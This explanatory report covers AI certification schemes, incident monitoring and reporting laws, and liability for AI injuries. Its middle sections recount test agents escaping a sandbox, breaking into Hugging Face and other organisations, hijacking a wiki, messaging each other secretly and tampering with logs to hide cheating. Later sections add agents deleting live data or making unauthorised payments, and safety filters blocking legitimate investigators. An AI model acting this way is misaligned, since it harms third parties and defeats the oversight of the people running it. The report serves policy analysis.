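Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received ISO 42001 certification, and its Fable 5 model was jailbroken the next year. The certifier could still have been right, because the certificate covered the company's process for assessing risks and didn't guarantee that an orderly process would catch every jailbreak.

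The certificate has some value. A company with no list of its AI systems and nobody in charge of them is unlikely to manage their risks well, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would probably expose both gaps.

### Certificates for AI agents

Private companies have started to sell certificates for AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks such as refunding a customer or editing a database. The best-known scheme is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up launched in 2025. It covers areas including security, privacy and reliability, and combines a review of the applicant's controls with repeated technical tests, in which testers try to make the agent leak data or give harmful answers. These tests make it closer to product certification than 42001 is.

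AIUC also sells insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to be strict, because it may lose money if an agent that passed goes wrong. But it also wants customers, and its incentive to be strict is weaker for very large losses because a policy pays only up to a limit.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a scheme called STAR for AI. At its first level, a company fills in a questionnaire about itself and publishes the answers. A buyer who sees the logo should find out which level it stands for.

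None of these schemes has a long enough record to show whether certified agents cause less harm. Even with a longer record, a fair comparison would have to separate the effect of certification from the effect of the company's own care, because careful companies are more likely to apply.

### Breast implants and paperwork

Europe has relied on outside certifiers, called notified bodies, for medical devices since the 1990s. To become one, an organization applies to its national authority, which checks its staff, methods and independence alongside experts from the European Commission and other countries. If the organization passes, the authority approves it to certify particular types of device. The manufacturer chooses a notified body from the approved list and pays it, which usually creates a conflict of interest.

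This process is stricter than it used to be, largely because of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP told its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its implants with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its factory visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the gel and prepared false records before each one. TÜV Rheinland didn't test any implants. It also didn't compare PIP's purchases of medical silicone with its implant sales, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little.

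French government inspectors found the gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the old rules, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of trouble. Rules the EU adopted that year require notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples.

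Like PIP, an AI company could deceive its certifier. It could submit one version of a model and sell another, or switch off an expensive safety filter after the assessment. The certifier could guard against this by buying access under an ordinary customer's name and repeating some of the tests.

The AI Act's procedure for outside assessment partly reflects this lesson. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical file, then keep the company under surveillance. If the evidence isn't good enough, the notified body must run its own tests, and as a last resort it can examine the trained model.

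Certifiers also need the right skills, since an expert on hip implants may know little about neural networks. The 2026 amendments allow notified bodies for medical devices and some other products to assess AI in those products under their existing approval for now, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That approval will specify which kinds of AI they may assess.

### Underwriters Laboratories

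American product testing grew out of fire insurance. Electric lighting was new and poorly understood in the 1890s, and faulty wiring burned down buildings. Insurers sent the engineer William Merrill to inspect the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The next year he used their money to open a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

UL tested products by overloading, heating and burning them, and manufacturers could put its label on those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors came to expect the label, so a manufacturer without it struggled to sell. By 1916 testing fees covered UL's costs. Its inspectors still visit factories unannounced, typically four times a year.

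Manufacturers paid for the tests, as PIP did, but the insurers would have paid for the fires if UL had been lenient. Insurers learned quickly when a product was bad, because electrical fires were common and investigators could often trace the cause. Insurers have no similar record of AI catastrophes to learn from. The model is better suited to the small, frequent mistakes that AI agents make, such as issuing wrong refunds, and AIUC has started with roughly this kind of mistake. UL Solutions, the company that grew out of the laboratory, now sells AI certification too.

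### Could Heron get a certificate?

Under the AI Act, Heron can't get a CE mark of its own, because the mark is for high-risk systems such as Veldkamp's program, not the general-purpose models they're built on. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament briefing. Developers can follow the code of practice instead, but they aren't legally presumed to comply with the Act, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

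Writing such a standard would be difficult. The helmet standard works because everyone knows what a helmet is for, but Heron has no fixed use. Galisai (2026), in a paper on the European standards, lists other difficulties: AI systems behave partly at random, depend heavily on their data and change over their lifetime, and the tests for them are immature. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

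Updates shorten the life of a certificate. If a full set of tests takes six weeks and Larkfield changes Heron every eight, each model is replaced two weeks after it is certified. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. If the system keeps learning, this doesn't include changes that its provider planned and documented in advance. It isn't obvious how these rules apply to Veldkamp if Larkfield replaces the model that Veldkamp's program runs on.

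Standards also become outdated. When the Commission made its request in May 2023, GPT-4 was two months old. The first standard took legal effect 41 months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has proposed licensed private certifiers. They would be much like the independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, except that the developers they certified would get some protection from lawsuits. A reader of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that no existing safety assessment was nearly good enough to support a certificate. Ball agreed, but said this was less true than a year earlier and that he expected the tests to mature. To discourage lenient certifiers, Ball would let the government withdraw a certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every company it had certified. That is a powerful threat, but carrying it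 out would punish careful companies along with careless ones, so officials might hesitate to do it.

For now, a certifier could honestly say only that a particular version of Heron passed particular tests on a particular date, which is closer to a test report than to a certificate of safety.

### Certifying the company or the use

A developer's organisation changes more slowly than its models, so a certificate for Larkfield's security, release decisions and handling of accidents could stay valid through many updates to Heron. PIP's quality system was certified too, which is a warning that the certifier should test what it can instead of only reading documents. For example, it could test security by hiring a team to try to steal the model's weights.

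The other option is to certify one use at a time. A certifier could run the hospital's medication-order assistant on 5,000 past orders, compare its mistakes with those of pharmacists, and approve it for that job on the condition that it uses a named version of Heron and a fixed set of tools, and that a pharmacist can overrule it. If Larkfield released a new version, the certifier could repeat the test fairly cheaply.

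Galisai proposes much the same division of labour for European standards. General standards would set out the process every provider must follow and the evidence it must produce, while each sector would set its own thresholds. Hospital experts, for example, would decide how many medication errors are tolerable, and hiring experts would decide what counts as a fair ranking.

This would work well for accidents in ordinary products, but it does little about catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will look for the least protected version of Heron or steal the weights, rather than go through the certified hospital assistant. The security part of a company certificate would help against theft, but the remaining danger depends on how Larkfield controls access to the model itself, which no certificate for a hospital or hiring product covers.

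## How are dangerous behaviour and accidents noticed once a model is running?

Audits and certificates go out of date quickly, so somebody has to watch what a model does in use. This has to start before release, because a developer's own staff use a new model first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get.

### Who can see what

| Source | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
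| The developer's logs and automated monitors | Requests, answers and actions on the developer's own systems, often with the model's written reasoning | Effects elsewhere; copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers |
| Users and business customers | The harm itself, such as a wrong dose | Whether the model, the software around it or a person caused it |
| Security staff at other companies | An intruder in their own systems | Who or what the intruder is |
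| Outside researchers | Traces on public websites; how released models behave | Internal models and private logs |
| Employees | Ignored warnings, and decisions that nobody wrote down | What other teams are doing |
| Public authorities | Whatever the law lets them demand | Events they have no reason to ask about |

An automated monitor is often a second AI model that reviews the first one's activity and can block an action or alert a person. It covers far more activity than any other method, but it can't observe effects outside the system, such as a patient falling ill. If the hospital assistant built on Heron doubles a dose, a nurse will probably notice first. If someone then reports the mistake to Larkfield, it can search its logs for the same mistake at other hospitals.

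Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). They also have to look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

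- *Late May.* During earlier training runs, an internal team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules.
- *27 June.* A security tool raises an alarm about agents probing the research network. The staff on call trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test needn't stop.
- *5 July.* Responders discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shuts that copy of the service down, makes repairs and resumes hacking tests two days later.
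- *11–13 July.* Agents break into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test, and download four private collections of code.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- *19–20 July.* A new alarm sends OpenAI's staff back to the logs. They find Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, contact the company and realise that both are investigating the same attack.
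- *21 July.* OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts, and says the company reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own test, which was about eight weeks after the first sign that agents were getting onto the internet.

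OpenAI had much of the evidence of the agents' dangerous behaviour all along. Its staff saw several pieces of it, but the managers responsible for incidents didn't understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer in its products but didn't use it during the test runs, so the company's most capable model was running with weaker monitoring than the models ordinary customers use. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on some of the test runs, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

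Hugging Face's investigators first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Developers could avoid blocking such requests by approving security teams for wider access before an emergency.

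### Six runs out of 141,006

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the logs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that an outside testing firm's environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about, although the models had been told they had no internet access. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

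The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had found all three by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything, so without the search the incidents would probably never have been discovered.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 1,000 runs, the chance of including even one of the six would have been about 4%. To find events this rare, a developer therefore has to keep its logs long enough to search all of them, which in practice means using software.

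In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there over two months (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks.

### What triggers a report

| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Highest penalty |
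|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer need not publish its report | $1 million, then $3 million |
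| Illinois act | Nearly the same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | The developer need not publish its report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | "Serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or, in the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

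The code also calls for an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. Makers of high-risk products such as hiring software will have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act, which a draft guide from the European Commission (2025) explains.

To learn about dangers before they become incidents, California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are based on the company's own assessment, so they will leave out any problem the company has overlooked.

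### A break-in where nobody gets hurt

Suppose that Heron, during an internal hacking test, gets into an accounting firm's computers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured. This didn't happen.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in is far too small.
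3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured. Larkfield did lose control, but there was no injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The first three parts clearly don't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the exception for tests also ruled out the fourth in OpenAI's case. That is less certain, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and acknowledges in its report that models sometimes tampered with their logs to hide that they had cheated. A lawyer could argue that the exception didn't apply, but would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

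New York and Illinois would probably reach the same result, since their definitions are so similar. Their shorter deadlines don't matter if the event doesn't have to be reported.

In the EU, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory of the code must report within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Heron is still unreleased. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, suggests that the Act might not cover OpenAI's case because of this exemption. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and had been on general release since 9 July. Whether or not the Act applies, the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone in July.

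The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported the wiki takeover to the AI Office but won't disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the "undue delay" standard.

In July 2026, New York's law had not taken effect, Illinois was just enacting its own, and California's law probably did not require a report. OpenAI told Hugging Face, the public and, according to its spokesperson, law enforcement and other authorities about the breach. Officials then used older powers to find out more. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under consumer protection law (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

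OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed trigger as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover Heron's break-in. It might not cover the wiki, where the agents apparently stole nothing. A regulator would still want to know about thousands of secret messages between agents.

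### Employees who speak up

An engineer who saw the June alarm and disagreed with the decision to continue could have warned the state, but might not have known whether the law would protect them. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. A few agents probing an internal network might not meet that standard, and if the company had no duty to report the event, it didn't break the act by failing to report it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected when they report a breach of the law.

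Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no equivalent, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies.

### How pilots report their mistakes

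In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't collect the reports, because pilots wouldn't have trusted the agency that punishes them. A pilot who makes a mistake describes it to NASA, which removes the names and warns others. If the FAA later finds out about the mistake some other way, it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as they reported it within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and have had no other violation in the previous five years. This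 protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't fine anybody, and American law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines must also notify the board immediately of certain events, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

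AI reporting has copied little of this. California does send incident reports to its emergency office and leave lawsuits to the attorney general, but no promise like NASA's keeps the two separate. In Illinois, the attorney general gets the reports directly. The EU's AI Office receives reports and imposes fines, though the Commission has said that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

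No country has an independent investigator for AI accidents either. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the behaviour of the models that attacked Hugging Face, but only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI's report is unusually candid about missed warnings, but after California's lawsuit, lawyers at other companies may want to leave such details out of their reports.

Limited immunity for AI developers who report incidents could help, but it would need stricter conditions than the immunity for pilots. Pilots risk their own lives in a crash, whereas a company might use reports to avoid punishment while taking the same risk again. Immunity could cover prompt reports of unintended events that caused no serious harm, and end if the company failed to fix the cause. It should protect the company only from state penalties, so that a victim such as Hugging Face could still seek compensation.

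### How regulators find side effects

Drug trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so the search continues after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect has 15 days to tell the FDA, even if nobody has proved that the drug caused it. Manufacturers report other side effects in regular summaries. Doctors and patients can also report directly, but a 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported.

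Reports are also poor at revealing an increase in a problem that is already common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004, five years after its approval, when a clinical trial showed the danger. Congress then told the FDA to look for problems itself. Through its Sentinel system, the FDA sends questions to insurers and hospitals, which search their own records and return mostly totals, so most patient records stay with the organisations that hold them.

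AI laws have copied the parts of drug safety monitoring that rely on companies to report, including fixed deadlines, regular summaries and channels for the public. They haven't copied Sentinel, although it might work even better for AI, because drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, while a developer can count almost every request to its hosted models. A regulator could ask five developers how many times per million tasks their agents tried to switch off a monitor last month, and get the answer without reading any conversations.

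### Too few reports or too many

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it little reason to look. Even a 72-hour deadline for reporting Anthropic's April break-ins wouldn't have started until July, when the company discovered them. A company that never searched its logs could leave incidents unreported without breaking the law. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to keep logs of internal tests and search them regularly, with an auditor checking that they do.

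High thresholds also leave near misses unreported. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have covered a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even without an injury, if the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiated amendments replaced that definition with one close to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents as a task for California in November.

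Reporting rules can also require too much. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, partly because a bank can be penalised for failing to file but rarely for filing too much. If every odd answer from a chatbot required a report, a small AI office would receive far more than it could review.

Statistics can help sort reports. Suppose 2% of reports about Heron (40 of 2,000) describe it switching off a monitor, compared with 0.2% of reports about other models (100 of 50,000). Drug regulators call the ratio between the two shares, here ten, a *proportional reporting ratio*. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but not proof, since one newspaper story can prompt many people to report the same thing.

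The most sensible arrangement is probably two reporting schedules. Developers would report injuries, thefts of weights and break-ins at other organisations within days, whether or not the model was on sale. They could include failed escapes and disabled monitors in the summary that California already collects every three months. The emergency office could then see whether these events were becoming more common without handling each one separately.

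### Reading users' conversations

Monitoring released models is harder to justify than monitoring internal tests, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. When the danger is rare, even an accurate monitor flags mostly innocent people. Suppose Heron has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Employees will then read the conversations of all these people, fewer than one in 100 of whom have done anything wrong.

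A slower, more careful monitor could check the flagged conversations before staff read them. If it wrongly passed on one in 50 of the harmless ones, staff would read about 200 of them a day instead of 10,000. The company could also delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep only the flagged ones. But the deleted logs might have revealed a danger that nobody knew to look for at the time, as Anthropic's old test logs did.

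Some hospitals and law firms pay for a service that stores nothing. Larkfield could still run an automatic monitor during each conversation, but it couldn't check afterwards what Heron had done. Those customers would have to keep the logs themselves and search them when Larkfield or a regulator warned of a problem.

These concerns apply only weakly to internal tests like the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents were working on the companies' own tasks, so searching every log would have exposed hardly any private information.

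## Who pays today when an AI system injures someone?

The state laws on frontier AI give victims no new right to sue, so an injured person has to rely on *tort law*, the general rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. Victims usually sue for *negligence*, which is a failure to take reasonable care, or under *product liability*, which covers harm from a defective product, or both. In most American states, product liability may require the seller to pay even if it was careful.

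### What the victim has to prove

| | Negligence | Product liability | Why AI makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the victim reasonable care | The defendant supplied a product | The victim may never have dealt with the developer; software may not count as a product |
| Breach or defect | The defendant was careless | The product had a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or poor warnings | Often nobody knows why a model did something |
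| Causation | The carelessness led to the injury in a foreseeable way | The defect led to the injury | Several companies, and sometimes a criminal, played a part |
| Damage | Usually physical injury or damage to property | The same | Many AI mistakes cost people only money or reputation |

The victim has to show that each of these is more likely than not. An engineer can often examine a failed brake and explain what went wrong, but even a model's developer may be unable to explain its failure. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's admission that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative system makes its choices. This is a problem for victims because many courts expect them to describe a safer design the company could have used. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026)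 argues that opaque models and long supply chains put victims at a systematic disadvantage.

By the time a victim sues, the developer may have replaced the model with one that doesn't make the same mistake. The victim needs the old version, or at least its logs, and should immediately ask the company to preserve them.

Carelessness can be hard to prove even when the mistake is obvious. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he hadn't shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a model that sometimes invents facts is careless in itself.

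### Is software a product?

In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they picked using a guidebook. The court held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product, as aviation charts already did. A chatbot that gives bad advice resembles the mushroom guide, while an agent that deletes files is more like a faulty tool.

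Later courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product. National Law Review contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, whereas a federal judge preferred to decide feature by feature. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If a court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the victim can still sue for negligence but has to prove that OpenAI was careless.

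### One injury, three companies

Suppose Pellworth, a Californian delivery company, handles orders for a firm that supplies hospitals with medicines. Pellworth uses an AI agent from Orrin, a software company, and the agent runs on Larkfield's model, Heron. An employee tells the agent to remove duplicate records. It deletes 4,000 of the supplier's live orders, along with the backups. A hospital runs out of a blood thinner, and a patient who gets the drug a day late has a stroke. The patient has $400,000 in medical bills and lost pay, and a jury would add $600,000 for pain and suffering.

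The patient first has to show that the delay caused the stroke. Suppose 3% of similar patients have a stroke even if they get the drug on time, and 5% do after a day's delay. Three of every five strokes after a delay would then have happened anyway, so the chance that the delay caused this one is only 40%. The patient would probably lose against all three companies, however badly the agent behaved. In general, if the risk rises from *r*₀ to *r*₁, the chance is:

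(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

This chance is more than half only if the risk more than doubles. If the delay raised the risk to 9%, the chance would be 67%.

Pellworth handles hospital orders and could foresee that losing them might hurt a patient, so a court would probably find that it owed a duty of care. To decide whether Pellworth was careless, a judge might use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It says a company should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose that having an employee approve mass deletions costs $5,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly risk of a $1 million injury. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so under this test Pellworth should have paid for the approvals.

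Pellworth can't simply blame the agent, because a Californian law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). Pellworth can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the deletion. Nobody can predict exactly which mistake an agent will make, but some scholars think harm counts as foreseeable if the general kind of mistake was. Pellworth would probably lose on that approach, because agents have deleted important data before. In July 2025, for example, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a customer's live database.

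Yao would use the agent's log to find where it went beyond the task its user had authorised. In one real case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised the approach but not the payment. Pellworth likewise authorised some deletions but not these, so part of the blame shifts towards the companies that designed the agent.

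The patient's best product liability claim is against Orrin, the application maker. Bystanders can usually sue, so the patient need not have bought or used the agent. It may be enough to show that Orrin's agent could delete thousands of orders without human approval, and that a confirmation step or a 30-day recovery bin would have prevented the harm. The patient doesn't have to explain why Heron chose those records. California law is fairly generous to victims here, because once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, Orrin has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

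Orrin's defence would be stronger if the agent came with a confirmation step and Pellworth had switched it off despite a clear warning. Even then, Orrin might have to pay something if it knew that many customers switched the step off.

*Larkfield.* The claim against the model developer is the hardest. The supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product. Every model makes mistakes, so one bad deletion doesn't prove that Heron was defective. It would help the patient if Larkfield's logs showed that Heron deleted the wrong records ten times as often as rival models, or that Larkfield had known about the problem and not told Orrin. A contract between Larkfield and Orrin can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't bind the patient.

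Suppose the patient wins in negligence and the jury puts 50% of the fault on Pellworth, 30% on Orrin and 20% on Larkfield. Orrin then goes bankrupt without insurance. In California, the patient can collect the full $400,000 of financial losses from either Pellworth or Larkfield, but each pays only its own share of the $600,000 for pain and suffering. The patient therefore loses Orrin's 30% share, $180,000, and collects $820,000 in total. Other states have different rules for dividing damages among defendants.

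The medicine supplier would have to rely mainly on its contract with Pellworth to recover its loss, because courts rarely award damages in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses.

### What American courts have decided so far

| Case | Allegation | Main defences | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot's design led to a 14-year-old's suicide | Free speech; the chatbot is a service | Most claims survived an early challenge; the parties then settled |
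| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | Misuse; ChatGPT didn't cause the death | No reported finding on liability |
| Tumbler Ridge lawsuits | OpenAI failed to warn the police about a future killer | The cases belong in Canada; no duty to warn | A ruling on access to chat logs, but no reported finding on liability |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024 after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked at length with the company's chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Conway treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about specific design features. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google over its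 alleged role in developing the technology, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. Larkfield could face a similar claim over Orrin's agent.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as it has protected songs and films from similar lawsuits. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. That criticism seems fair, since people read a chatbot's answers much as they read anything else. But even if the answers are speech, a victim could base a claim on a missing age check or a failure to end a dangerous conversation.

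In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). No appeal court had reviewed Conway's reasoning before the settlement, and other judges are free to reject it.

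AI companies may also claim *platform immunity* under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. This defence has often worked for social media companies, but it looks weaker for chatbots, which generate their own answers.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. OpenAI denied causing the death. In its answer that November, it argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

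Many other families have sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed out a "sycophantic" chatbot that agreed with users too readily, even about delusions or suicide. Such a pattern may be easier to prove than a defect in a single answer, because the company's own tests might have revealed it.

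Proving causation is probably the families' biggest obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act rather than the result of a defendant's carelessness, although there are exceptions. Many of the users were already unwell when they turned to ChatGPT, so OpenAI can argue that the harm might have happened anyway, as the companies could about the patient's stroke. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible.

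On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its staff discussed calling the police and decided not to, but the shooter opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). His apology does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

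Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bereaved families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Global News counted 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege negligence, and the victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

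In September, OpenAI asked a U.S. court to send the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The move could cost the plaintiffs a lot of money, because Canadian courts limit most awards for pain and suffering to less than C$500,000.

OpenAI also argues, in a filing that became public on 7 December, that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. That duty comes from a 1976 California ruling about a patient who told a psychologist he planned to kill a woman and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI can point out that it is not a therapist. A broad duty to warn could also lead it to report thousands of harmless users, since most alarms about rare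 dangers are false.

The allegation that ChatGPT actively helped the shooter is different, because people generally have no duty to stop a stranger's crime but do have a duty not to make one more likely through their own carelessness. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that ChatGPT's help made a difference to the attack. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Either side could use these figures, because so many refusals also suggest that the company had plenty of warning.

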